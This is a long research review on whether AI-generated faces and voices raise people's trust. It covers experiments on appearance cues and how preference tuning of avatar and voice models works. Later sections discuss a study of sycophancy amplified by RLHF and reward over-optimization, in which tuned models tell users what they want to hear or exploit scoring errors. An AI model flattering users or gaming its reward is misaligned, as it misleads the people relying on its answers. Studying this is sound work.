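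Generated faces and voices had their largest advantage over ordinary portraits and unrehearsed speech, and no detectable advantage over stock photographs of the same people or speakers who were making an effort. The simplest explanation is that modern generators produce something like a good professional portrait or a practiced voice, which people trust more than everyday ones whether or not AI made them. The Narakeet study supports this most directly, because the voices and listeners stayed the same and only the human speakers' effort changed. The explanation is less certain for faces, because Long and colleagues not only used better photographs but also changed the generator and kept each person's identity.

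The negative results come from faces that looked artificial or that people believed were artificial. A photorealistic avatar doesn't look artificial, but people may still believe it is. An experiment closer to the real situation would tell participants they are meeting an AI, show them either one invented face or none, and measure how much they rely on its advice.

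## Can designers raise trust by changing an agent's face or voice?

With current software, designers can make a realistic face look more or less trustworthy by changing a single number. In experiments, changing an agent's appearance often affected how trustworthy people said it was, but it affected their behavior less consistently.

### A trust dial for realistic faces

Oosterhof and Todorov's model works on computer-drawn face shapes. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to StyleGAN2, which generates faces that can pass for photographs. StyleGAN2 represents each face as a list of 512 numbers, and engineers call the space of all such lists its latent space.

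The team generated 1,004 faces and had at least 30 people rate each face on each of 34 attributes, which came to more than a million ratings. For every attribute, they then gave each of the 512 numbers a weight:

predicted rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*z*₅₁₂

Here the *z*s are the face's numbers and the *w*s are the weights. With 512 weights and only about a thousand faces, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers therefore penalized large weights and tested each model on faces they hadn't used to fit it.

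The weights for an attribute together give a direction in latent space. A designer can move a face along that direction by addition, as in Oosterhof and Todorov's model. Moving a face toward trustworthiness changes its smile, gaze and shape, and makes it more feminine. To edit a photograph of a real person, the software first searches for the 512 numbers that make StyleGAN2 produce a close likeness, then changes them.

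For trustworthiness and all but three of the other attributes, the models predicted between half and almost four-fifths of the variation in average ratings. Individual raters are harder to predict. If a model predicts 60% of the variation in average ratings, and any two raters correlate at 0.25, as in the earlier example, its predictions would correlate with one person's ratings at only about 0.41. It would rank two random faces the same way that person does about 63% of the time.

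Peterson and colleagues then tested whether moving a face along these directions changes how people judge it. In 20 experiments with 1,000 new participants, they altered 50 generated or 50 real faces along one of ten attributes. Each face appeared at the average level of the attribute and half a standard deviation above and below it. Ratings of trustworthiness rose as intended for both the generated and the real faces. The changes were modest, so the experiments don't show how far a designer could alter a face before it looked odd.

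Making a face look more trustworthy also changes other impressions. Across the 1,004 faces, trustworthiness correlated with dominance at −0.81, so a more trustworthy-looking adviser will usually look less dominant. Looking smart was almost unrelated to looking trustworthy (0.02). Peterson and colleagues show how to remove the part of one adjustment that overlaps with another, which would let a designer change one impression while holding the other roughly constant. Most of their raters were White Americans, and the generator produced too few Black faces, so these adjustments may work less well for other audiences and faces.

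*Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* describes reverse correlation, a different way to find trust cues for socially interactive agents. Researchers generate many random variations of a 3D face, ask people to judge them, and work out statistically which features drive the judgments. They don't have to guess those features in advance.

### From still faces to talking characters

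In *To trust or not to trust?* (2024), Siehl, Kammler-Sücker and colleagues tested whether the older kind of model still works when the face belongs to a moving character. They made seven versions of each of 30 male faces, ranging from very untrustworthy to very trustworthy, and put them all on the same gently breathing body. Thirty-four people rated silent seven-second clips of the 210 characters. Ratings rose steadily from the least to the most trustworthy version. Judging by the test statistic, this trend accounts for about a quarter of the variation left after allowing for differences between raters and between the 30 faces.

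In a second study with 49 people, 12 of the characters spoke harmless sentences such as "Bears eat a lot of honey". The voices came from people trying to sound likeable, neutral or hostile, and the researchers matched the friendliest voices to the most trustworthy faces. Ratings rose again but leveled off at the trustworthy end, and no character averaged more than about 75 out of 100. Siehl and colleagues conclude that the voices strengthened the effect, but they never paired a friendly voice with an untrustworthy face, so the study can't show how much the voice contributed.

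Van der Biest, Verschooren and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, used deepfake software to animate 120 faces from Oosterhof and Todorov's model, so that each introduced himself by name. One hundred people rated the trustworthy-looking faces 0.36 standard deviations higher than the untrustworthy-looking ones. The neutral faces scored 0.25 higher than the untrustworthy-looking ones, and the trustworthy-looking faces scored only 0.11 higher than the neutral ones.

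Oosterhof and Todorov found the same asymmetry in still faces. A company whose avatar has a forbidding face could therefore raise trust a fair amount by changing it, but a company whose avatar already has an ordinary face has less to gain.

### Realistic or cartoon

Designers also choose how realistic an avatar looks. *Balancing Realism and Trust* (2025), a news item from the German research institute CAIS, describes an experiment by Jasmin Baake, Josephine Schmitt and Julia Metag, who had expected people to trust cartoon-like avatars more. Each of 491 German adults watched a one-minute video in which an avatar explained gene therapy for color blindness. The avatar was realistic or cartoon-like, and male or female. Participants then rated its expertise, integrity and benevolence on 5-point scales.

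The realistic avatars scored higher on all three, by about 0.2 standard deviations for expertise, 0.3 for integrity and 0.4 for benevolence. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random viewer of a realistic avatar would give a higher benevolence rating than a random viewer of a cartoon avatar about 61% of the time. Male avatars scored higher for expertise but not for integrity or benevolence.

Baake and her colleagues made only one video of each kind, so the realistic avatars may also have been more attractive or moved more smoothly. Participants rated the realistic avatars only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, so the experiment compared somewhat realistic avatars with plainly artificial ones. The result may not apply to the best current video models.

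*The Impact of Avatar Stylization on Trust*, a more involved experiment by Canales, Roble and Neff, found no significant difference in trust ratings between realistic avatars, caricatured ones and ones in between. In virtual reality, 66 people imagined that they had a lump in a kidney and interviewed three doctors, one in each style, by choosing from preset questions. The researchers had balanced the doctors' answers in advance, and they rotated the styles so that each doctor appeared in all three across participants.

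When participants had to choose a doctor for a second opinion, 48% picked the one in the middle style, and 26% picked each of the other two. This result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). But Canales and colleagues cite an earlier study by McDonnell and colleagues in which people found the most abstract and the most realistic characters the most trustworthy. The middle style may have an advantage, but the evidence for it is weak.

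Gao, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Virtual Agents*, likewise found that people trusted stylized agents about as much as realistic ones. The study had only 27 participants, too few to rule out a modest difference. Participants did trust older-looking agents more.

### Familiar people and doctors' coats

An avatar can also gain trust by resembling a trusted person or a member of a trusted profession. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* describes an experiment with two AI-driven agents in virtual reality. One looked and sounded like a professor the participants knew, and the other had a generic appearance. Both had the same knowledge of game development, but participants rated the familiar one as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable.

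The announcement gives no sample size or effect size. Familiarity also may not fully explain the result. The professor, Robert Howard, works in game development, the subject the agents were discussing, so participants could reasonably have associated his face with his expertise, which the agent lacked. Testing a copy of a familiar person with no expertise in the subject would help separate the two explanations.

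Clothes and titles can have a similar effect. In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (Ashrafi, Graf and colleagues, 2025), 47 people filled in a health survey while six avatars took turns reading the questions aloud. Two wore medical clothing and had "Dr." in their names. Participants rated these two at about 3.9 out of 5 for competence, compared with 3.13 for a casually dressed male avatar, although all six did the same job.

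At the end of the experiment, 44 participants chose a favorite avatar for this kind of survey. Twenty-eight picked a doctor, 14 picked one of the two casually dressed avatars, two picked a talking beaver, and nobody picked a woman in goth style. The experiment can't separate the effect of the clothes from that of the title. But together they are an easy cue to add, and unlike a smile, they imply a specific qualification that the software doesn't have.

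### Changing the voice

The evidence on agents' voices is thinner. Gao and colleagues found that the voice had a negligible effect on trust, though they tested only the same 27 participants. Canales and colleagues played their three doctors' recordings to 63 people online without showing the avatars, and ratings of the doctors' ability, benevolence and integrity did not differ significantly. The recordings varied only as much as three competent actors ordinarily would, so other voices could still have an effect. When Belin and colleagues morphed a recorded "hello", ratings clearly changed.

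Voice cloning can make an agent sound like the user. Siqi Guo, one of the Purdue researchers, says participants felt more immersed once they heard what they took to be their own voice. Immersion isn't the same as trust, however, and making an agent resemble the user can reduce trust. Canales and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched a speech by an avatar made to match them, found it uncanny and trusted it less.

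### When people have to act

*The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (Barrow and Moore, 2025) measured trust by how much people would risk, as well as by their ratings. The researchers used a Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto a mask, and gave it eight faces that differed in eye size, eye shape and eyebrow thickness. Each of 32 participants rated all eight faces and decided how many tokens to send each one in a trust game. They never learned what the robot returned, and the only real stake was a chance to win a £25 voucher.

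Round eyes raised the average trust rating from 3.75 to 4.31 out of 7, about half a standard deviation. They also led people to send more tokens, an increase of about 0.4 standard deviations as estimated from the test statistic, so the effects on behavior and ratings were fairly similar in size. Eye size made no overall difference to either measure, although Barrow and Moore had expected large eyes to increase trust. Some participants described the large eyes as "alien in appearance".

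Van der Biest and colleagues found no such effect on behavior in their much larger main experiment. In each round, 199 people watched a cloud of moving dots and decided whether it was drifting left or right. As they watched, an animated adviser with a trustworthy-looking or untrustworthy-looking face said "left" or "right". The researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would agree more with the trustworthy-looking advisers when the dots were hard to read and the advice was correct.

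In those rounds, participants' answers matched the advice 78.3% of the time when the adviser looked trustworthy and 79.2% when he looked untrustworthy. Even at the favorable end of the confidence interval, a trustworthy face would have raised agreement by less than one percentage point. The adviser's face also made no difference to how fast or confidently people answered. The advice itself did influence them, since they were right more often on equally hard rounds when it was correct.

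The robot's partners could judge it only by its face, and the money they sent depended on its goodwill, while the people watching dots had some evidence of their own and no obvious reason to suspect that the adviser wanted to mislead them. Van der Biest and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people did follow trustworthy-looking advisers more often, and faster, when the choice depended on personal value and had no correct answer. Looks may therefore matter more when someone asks an AI which sofa to buy than when they can check its answer against what they see.

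Appearance may affect trust even less under time pressure. In *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people three minutes to shut down a beeping, flashing device. Two virtual advisers, placed in the real room through mixed reality, gave them contradictory instructions at several steps. Both advisers portrayed the same actor, one as a modeled 3D character and the other as a three-dimensional recording.

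Trust ratings for the modeled character and the recording didn't differ detectably, and participants didn't consistently follow either one. Among those who removed only one cable, seven followed the character and four followed the recording. At a later step, eight followed the recording and six followed the character. When the instructions conflicted, people followed whichever they heard first 65% of the time. De Souza Cardoso and colleagues calculate that a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more, so appearance may still have a smaller effect.

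### From photographs to conversation

The experiments used different scales, so the table gives effects in standard deviations (SD) where the published figures allow it.

| What changed | Participants | Ratings | Choices or actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's eyes, from narrow to round | 32 | +0.5 SD | +0.4 SD in tokens sent |
| Adviser's face, from untrustworthy to trustworthy | 100 for ratings, 199 for actions | +0.4 SD | −0.9 percentage points in agreement, not significant |
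| Science presenter, from cartoon to realistic | 491 | +0.2 to +0.4 SD | Ratings only |
| Style of a virtual doctor | 66 | No significant difference in trust | 48% chose the middle style, 26% each of the others |
| Adviser, modeled or recorded | 21 | No significant difference in trust | No consistent difference |
| Clothes and title, from casual to doctor | 47 | About +0.7 points out of 5 for competence | 28 of 44 chose a doctor |

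The clearest effects on trust ratings are between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations. An increase of half a standard deviation would move an average agent to about the 69th percentile. The effects may be smaller in a real product, because someone who opens a bank's app usually sees only one avatar. In every experiment in the table except the one on science presenters, each person could compare several versions, which makes differences easier to notice.

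Results from photographs also don't always carry over to animated agents. Canales and colleagues cite studies by Ferstl and colleagues in which narrow faces looked less aggressive on highly realistic characters, as they do in photographs, but more aggressive on abstract and fairly realistic ones. A designer who applied a finding from photographs to a cartoon character could get the opposite effect.

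Movement can also undo a good first impression. Different actors played the doctors in Canales and colleagues' experiment, and one of them, a white man, did badly in every style. Only 15% of participants chose him, and 62% ranked him last. Yet 63 other people who saw only still images rated his realistic version as more trustworthy than the other male doctor's. Among another 61 people, who watched silent videos, he lost that advantage and was the least trusted of the three doctors across all styles.

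Since the recordings alone had produced no significant difference either, the cause was probably how he moved, which could reflect the actor's body language or errors in transferring it to the avatar. When the researchers asked participants why they had chosen their favorite doctor, 44 of the 66 mentioned qualifications or the quality of the answers, which the researchers had taken care to balance. Only three mentioned features of the avatar, such as its realism or facial motion. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether an avatar influenced them.

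Most of these agents delivered recorded lines, and even the virtual doctors could answer only three fixed questions. In a real conversation, users can ask follow-up questions and notice when an answer makes no sense. Those exchanges could weaken the influence of a face, much as a partner's track record did in Rezlescu and colleagues' trust game. But the agent would also have more chances to nod, smile and sound concerned. The Purdue agents came closest to real conversation, but the reported results are all ratings. None of these experiments measured whether people bought, borrowed or donated more.

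## How are avatars and voices tuned on human approval?

In the experiments above, a researcher or designer decided what to change, such as an agent's eyes or clothes. Developers can also train a model on people's approval. They have the model generate several versions of a video or voice, ask judges which is best, and train it to produce more like the ones the judges chose. This can change an avatar in ways that no designer asked for. The criteria HeyGen has published for the judges of two of its models cover likeness, naturalness, expressiveness and synchronization, but not trust.

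### Training on comparisons

Preference tuning starts with a working model, such as one that can read any script aloud. Its readings of the same script differ because the process is partly random. A judge picks the better of two readings, and the developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the preferred reading more likely and the other less likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with one formula. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

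loss = −log σ(β × *m*)

*m* = log(*p*(*w*) / *p*₀(*w*)) − log(*p*(*l*) / *p*₀(*l*))

Here *w* is the winning output and *l* the losing one. For a given script, *p* is the probability the model in training assigns to an output, and *p*₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model assigns to it. The margin *m* measures how far training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural, and the developers choose the positive number β.

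Suppose β is 0.1, as in *EchoAvatar* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that animates a character from sound. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, *m* is 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Training then makes the winner 7.4 times as probable and divides the loser's probability by 7.4. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so *m* is now 2 − (−2) = 4, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 4) = −log 0.599 = 0.513.

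A sevenfold change in the probability of a spoken sentence can come from small changes throughout it. The model in *HeyGen Voice* (Andreev, Gusev and colleagues, 2026) generates speech as a sequence of audio codes. If a sentence took 200 codes, making each one 1% more probable would multiply the probability of the whole sentence by about 7.3.

We can also read the 0.599 as a prediction that judges will prefer this winner about 60% of the time. If they did split 60 to 40, the average loss would be lowest at about this margin, and a larger margin would raise it. Training would keep widening the margin if nearly all of them preferred the winner. DPO therefore pushes a model further toward features that most judges like than toward features that divide them.

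### Reward models and the penalty for drifting

People can't judge every output that a model produces during training, so developers often train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each output a score, and a common formula turns two scores into a prediction:

chance that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B)

If output A scores 2.0 and output B scores 1.6, the reward model predicts that voters will prefer A 60% of the time. Developers fit the model to past votes and then use it to score new outputs.

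Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is one way to train on such scores. The model generates several outputs for the same input, and GRPO compares each output's score with the group's average. If four readings of a sentence score 3.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 3.3, the average is 3.5, so training makes the second and third more likely and the other two less likely.

A reward model is only reliable for outputs like those it learned from, and a generator trained to raise its score may find outputs that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In simplified form, training tries to maximize:

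average reward − β × average of log(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))

The second average, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, runs over the outputs *y* that the tuned model generates. It is zero when the two models are the same, and it grows as the tuned model more often generates outputs that the original would rarely generate. DPO has no separate penalty, but a larger β in DPO likewise keeps the tuned model closer to the original.

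The penalty limits how much a model changes, whether or not the change is good for users. It penalizes a shift toward an overconfident tone no more than an equally large shift toward clearer speech.

### Avatar V

*Avatar V* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) describes HeyGen's video model, which takes a video of a real person and generates new ones in which that person appears to speak a given audio track. Preference tuning is the last of the model's five training stages.

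More than 100 freelance annotators compare pairs of generated videos on identity preservation, expression naturalness and audio-visual synchronization. Their choices provide preference pairs for DPO and data for the reward models. HeyGen mainly uses GRPO, rewarding identity fidelity, motion naturalness and visual quality, and penalizing drift.

The company pays annotators a bonus for agreeing with reviewers who check their work, and sends those who fall below a threshold for recalibration. It reports agreement above 85% across all task types. Annotators can check identity against the person's reference video and synchronization against the sound, so high agreement on these can reflect real accuracy. They have no such standard for how natural an expression looks, so high agreement there may only mean that they have learned the reviewers' taste.

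Identity preservation also limits how much tuning can change a face. If the model gave a customer a rounder face or a different mouth, the video would lose on that criterion. Tuning can change expressions more freely, because the same person can smile more or less.

Annotators also compared the finished model, Avatar V, with four competing systems. They rated the videos on six qualities, including lip synchronization and visual quality, and chose the video they preferred overall. They preferred Avatar V in 69% to 86% of cases. These results don't show how much preference tuning contributed, because the competitors are not earlier versions of the same model. But overall preference can still shape the product, because HeyGen uses side-by-side comparisons of its own model versions to guide release decisions.

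A high score on one criterion doesn't make a video realistic. Avatar V scored 8.97 on an automatic measure of how well lips match sound, compared with 7.93 for real recordings. Yet annotators who saw a generated video next to the real one identified the real one 77.8% of the time.

### HeyGen Voice and its adjustable adapter

HeyGen's voice model, published in October 2026, clones a speaker's voice from a recording and fits the delivery to a picture of the scene. The user also supplies a script and a delivery style.

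HeyGen tunes the model in two stages. The first uses GRPO, without listener votes, to reward speech that software can transcribe correctly and that a speaker-recognition system matches to the right person. These rewards don't measure emphasis, rhythm or emotion, so HeyGen then uses DPO to make the delivery more expressive.

In the first round of DPO, an automatic judge, an AI model that can process sound, rates how expressively each candidate delivers the script and how well it preserves the speaker's identity. In the second round, human listeners compare candidates from the model trained in the first round and choose the delivery they find "more expressive and more natural". Their choices correct the model where they disagree with the automatic judge.

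HeyGen stores the result of DPO in an adapter, a compact set of changes that leaves the original weights intact:

*W*′ = *W* + *s* × Δ*W*

*W* stands for the original weights, Δ*W* for the changes learned from the preferences and *s* for the adapter's strength. Setting *s* to 0 restores the original model, and raising it adds more of what the judges and listeners favored. Halving *s* halves the change in the weights, but not necessarily the change in the sound. Evaluators could therefore play the same words in the same voice at several strengths and measure what tuning on approval has added. At *s* = 0, the model still includes the tuning for intelligibility and likeness, but not the tuning for expressiveness.

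The evaluation covered broader questions than the training did. In one test, listeners in five languages compared voices on 245 combinations of script and recording, including on which voice they would choose to narrate an entire educational lesson. On that question, HeyGen's scene-adapted voice won 61.5% of the decided votes against ElevenLabs v4, a competing system, although the two tied on naturalness (50.2%). HeyGen attributes the preference to the picture, which placed every speaker in a podcast studio. People who had recorded themselves on everyday devices sounded like professional narrators in an acoustically treated room, so a polished delivery need not reflect any experience of narrating or teaching.

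In another test, 43 volunteers watched videos of their own digital doubles and rated how comfortable they would be with each voice representing them. HeyGen's two settings averaged 76.1 and 72.6 out of 100, compared with 63.1 for the best competitor. HeyGen presents all these answers as evaluation results, not as training data.

### Confidence as a style setting

Along with the script, the voice model receives a caption of a few sentences that describes how the speaker should sound. The published example describes an existing recording of a man talking in a moving car. It describes his delivery as "very confident and self-assured" and his rhythm and articulation as suggesting that "he is in control of the subject matter".

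When a customer uses the system, a language model writes a caption of this kind from the picture and the requested style. The script is a separate input, so a customer can request a confident delivery whatever the script says. The published design includes no check on whether the script is true or its author was sure of it. The tenant from the first section could hear a wrong deadline for her letter in the same assured voice as the right one.

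The system also has a numerical control for pitch variation, from flat to animated. A developer could use this control or the caption to build the hesitant voice described earlier, but that voice would need an estimate of doubt, which HeyGen's voice model doesn't receive.

### Three research systems

*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a reward model for speech. Human raters scored about 6,600 synthetic conversations on qualities including expressiveness, intonation, pacing and human-likeness. The reward model learned to describe the pitch, loudness and length of vowels before giving its scores. On conversations from a different speech system, its scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.465. Ratings from two randomly chosen halves of the human panel correlated at 0.532, so the model's agreement with the raters was fairly close to their agreement with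 each other.

Shen and colleagues then used it to tune a spoken assistant with GRPO, generating four candidate replies to each prompt. Raters compared the tuned and original assistants on 50 new prompts and found the tuned one more natural on 82% of them, against 12% for the original. The team also wrote a rubric for the words of a reply, and it favors a "friendly, approachable, and engaging tone by default". The training reward used only the rubric's item on simplicity of language, not the one on tone.

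In another experiment, they trained the reward model itself by reinforcement learning, with a penalty equal to the distance between its score and the human rating. This scoring rule failed because the model ended up giving nearly every recording the same score, which kept the expected penalty low.

Chen and colleagues tuned the body movements of an animated character. For each audio clip, the model generated eight candidates, and annotators picked the best and the least plausible to form a pair for DPO. The team discarded pairs without a clear difference in quality. They also tried GRPO with two automatic scores, one for motion quality and one for how well the motion matched the sound.

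Both methods reportedly improved people's ratings, but the evidence is weak. On a scale from −2 to 2, DPO raised overall preference for conversational gestures by 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.44. The intervals for all the other gains from tuning also include zero. An automatic measure of how much the generated movements differ from real ones rose from 9.5 to 12.4 with DPO and to 24.1 with GRPO. Tuning clearly moved the character's movements away from recorded human motion, but it's uncertain whether people liked the result better.

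DPO can also work without judges. Ki, Jang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Avatar Forcing* to train a talking head to react to its user, for example by smiling when the user smiles. Many listeners in the training recordings were stiff, and reactions are hard to grade because many different ones are appropriate. For each pair, the researchers took the movement in a real recording as the winner. The loser came from a separate model that received only the avatar's own speech and so could not react to the user. The researchers chose real reactions as the "preferred" ones without anyone voting on them.

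### What the judges compare

| System | Who or what supplies the preference | Criteria in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Avatar V* | Annotators and reward models | Identity, natural expression and motion, synchronization, visual quality |
| *HeyGen Voice* | An automatic judge, then listeners | Expressiveness and likeness to the speaker, then expressiveness and naturalness |
| *GSRM* | A reward model trained on human ratings | Human-likeness, expressiveness, intonation, pacing and similar qualities, simple language |
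| *EchoAvatar* with DPO | Annotators | Best and least plausible movement |
| *Avatar Forcing* | Real recordings | Reacting to the user |

None of these criteria mentions trust, honesty or reliability, and neither do HeyGen's evaluation questions or the ones Shen's and Chen's teams asked their raters. The closest are HeyGen's questions about narrating a lesson and representing oneself, since people may want a trustworthy voice for both. Judges could still favor trust cues without being asked about them, if the version that seems more natural or expressive also tends to look or sound more trustworthy.

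### Preferences change when people listen

People who judge a spoken assistant hear its words and voice together. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested how this affects what people prefer. They took 100 prompts, each with two answers from language models. One group read the answers, and another heard the same words in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group rated each answer from 1 to 100.

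Readers and listeners favored the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, barely more than chance. Some of this disagreement is noise, but probably not all of it. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers. If both groups had the same preferences, and the differences between answers were as reliable as the ratings, we would expect the groups to agree on about 78 prompts. That estimate is probably too high, because such differences tend to be less reliable than the ratings themselves. The groups agreed more often when both had a clear favorite.

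Listeners also gave ratings about six points higher overall than readers did, and saw less difference between the answers. When listeners picked a winner, it led by an average of 28 points, compared with 42 for readers. When explaining their choices, listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often, while readers more often mentioned "detail". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners consider whether an answer serves the person, while readers look more closely at its content. But the answers were written to be read, so answers written for speech might produce a different pattern.

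Listeners rated the audio quality separately from the answer, but when a listener rated the audio one standard deviation higher, they rated the answer about 7.8 points higher. Better sound may raise ratings of the answer, or people who like an answer may rate its sound more generously. If better sound does raise ratings of the answer, a developer who tunes a speech-to-speech model on listeners' choices will reward some answers for how they sound.

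## Will tuning on approval converge on trust cues?

The judges who tune avatars vote on qualities like naturalness and expressiveness, not on trust. Tuning could still make avatars look and sound more trustworthy if three things are true:

1. Judges tend to prefer faces and voices that seem trustworthy.
2. Training a model to produce what judges prefer also strengthens whatever traits go along with it.
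3. Nothing else in the reward counteracts this, since the judges rate how an avatar looks and sounds and not whether its advice is right.

Selecting avatars for approval almost inevitably also selects for traits correlated with approval. If judges prefer trustworthy-looking avatars, developers who never thought about trust will end up with avatars that people trust more, even if the advice has not improved. There is little direct evidence on whether judges have this preference. Whether anything counteracts the drift depends on what each developer rewards.

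### How selection moves a trait that nobody selected

Chen and colleagues' annotators chose the best of eight candidate animations for each audio clip. If approval follows a bell curve, the best of eight candidates lies on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose approval correlates at 0.3 with a trust cue, such as the upturn of the mouth. The winner's cue is then above average by:

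0.3 × 1.42 ≈ 0.43 standard deviations

The table gives the same calculation for other correlations and other numbers of candidates.

| Correlation between approval and the cue | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The correlation matters more than the number of candidates. Even a correlation of 0.3 leaves a clear pattern in the training data. If annotators pick both the best and the worst of the eight clips, as they did in Chen and colleagues' study, the winner's trust cue is 0.85 standard deviations stronger on average, and it is the stronger of the two in about 73% of pairs.

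These standard deviations describe the spread among candidates for one script, and that spread may be small. If the upturn of the mouth varies by only half a millimeter from clip to clip, the mouth in the winning clip turns up about 0.2 millimeters more than average, and viewers may not notice.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which covers most tuning on approval. When the drift penalty keeps tuning gentle, the average level of any trait changes by roughly:

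change in trait ≈ covariance of trait and reward / β

The covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and β is the weight of the drift penalty from the previous section. When tuning is stronger, rare outputs with extremely high rewards have more influence and can reverse the direction of the change.

The researchers tested the idea on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers, agreement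 rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

Selection can weaken a trait as easily as strengthen it. If judges preferred stern presenters, tuning on their approval would make avatars look less trustworthy.

Something similar has happened with generated faces. *FaceScore* (2024) describes an image generator that began to draw larger, unobstructed faces seen from the front after it was tuned with an automatic score for face quality. According to the paper, the score favored larger faces because they contain more detail.

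### Repeated rounds and the drift penalty

Developers often tune a model more than once. If every round selected the best of eight, and the spread and the correlation stayed the same, the trust cue would rise by 0.43 standard deviations per round, or just over 2 after five rounds.

But selection also reduces variety. If a model learned to produce only clips like the winners, its approval scores would have about 61% of their original spread. The second round would then add only 0.26 standard deviations, and the total gain would level off at around 1.1. Real systems may lose less variety. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, DPO lowered a measure of movement variety only from 20.70 to 19.67, and GRPO raised it slightly, to 20.89.

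The drift penalty limits how far a model moves, but it does not change how much the trust cue rises with each gain in approval. Suppose approval is the reward, and approval and the cue both follow bell curves and are measured in standard deviations. When β, the penalty's weight, is 1, approval rises by 1 and the cue by, say, 0.3. Halving β to 0.5 doubles both gains, to 2 and 0.6. The penalty also measures drift from the model at the start of the round, so drift can build up if each round starts from the result of the last.

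Developers could counteract the drift. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from rising is to subtract a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs from the reward. In the avatar example, the developer would subtract 0.3 times the trust cue. The corrected reward would no longer correlate with the cue, and approval would still rise about 95% as much as before for the same total drift.

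Going by these numbers, a developer could stop the drift and lose little approval. But the cue is hard to measure reliably. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector makes errors, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them.

### Do judges prefer faces that look trustworthy?

The nearest evidence comes from still images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, either by image quality or by aesthetic preference. Participants thought all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The participants then rated each face for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

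The researchers compared the real photographs in each set with one another, so flaws in generated images can't explain the results. Participants gave higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. They also tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more trustworthy, but the evidence for this was weaker.

The result is weak evidence that judges prefer trustworthy-looking faces. People often find the same faces attractive and trustworthy, and the analysis did not separate the two. Participants also rated the faces after ranking them, so someone who had just put a face first may have rated it more generously.

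Mannering and colleagues also examined five reward models that developers had trained on people's choices between images. They used software to change one facial attribute at a time in 100 portraits. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five models, at 0.49 to 0.68. The attributes did not include trustworthiness, and smiling was not in the top five for any of these models. But one model gave lower scores to narrow eyes, which also made Barrow and Moore's robot look less trustworthy.

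Generators tuned on people's preferences produced younger and more feminine faces, and sometimes drew attractive faces even when the prompt asked for unattractive ones. The effect on trust is unclear, because feminine faces tend to look more trustworthy, but so do older ones. Sofer and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a face can become more attractive without looking more trustworthy.

Release decisions based on side-by-side comparisons can favor attractive faces too. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard that ranked AI-generated faces against real photographs. When the generated faces were much more attractive (67.9 against 34.1 out of 100), they led by 124 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7), they led narrowly.

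Image generators already tend to produce attractive faces. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* tested 27 generators with prompts that didn't mention looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated images, human raters found the faces more attractive than photographs, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a 7-point scale. Preference tuning may be one cause, but the generators also differ in training data and filtering, so the audit can't show how much the tuning contributed.

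In *Building Trust Through Voice* (2024), a study of voice assistants, people found positive and neutral tones more attractive than negative ones, and attractive voices seemed more trustworthy. A positive tone was not significantly more attractive than a neutral one. If judges vote for attractive voices, tuning may therefore remove an unfriendly tone without making a neutral voice any warmer.

As of December 2026, no computer-science preprint appears to measure how trustworthy an avatar or voice seems before and after preference tuning, although such a study could exist elsewhere, such as in a psychology journal. The claim that tuning strengthens trust cues is therefore still a prediction.

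### When the reward is wrong

Tuning that exploits a reward model's mistakes is called reward over-optimization. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the outputs stop improving and eventually get worse.

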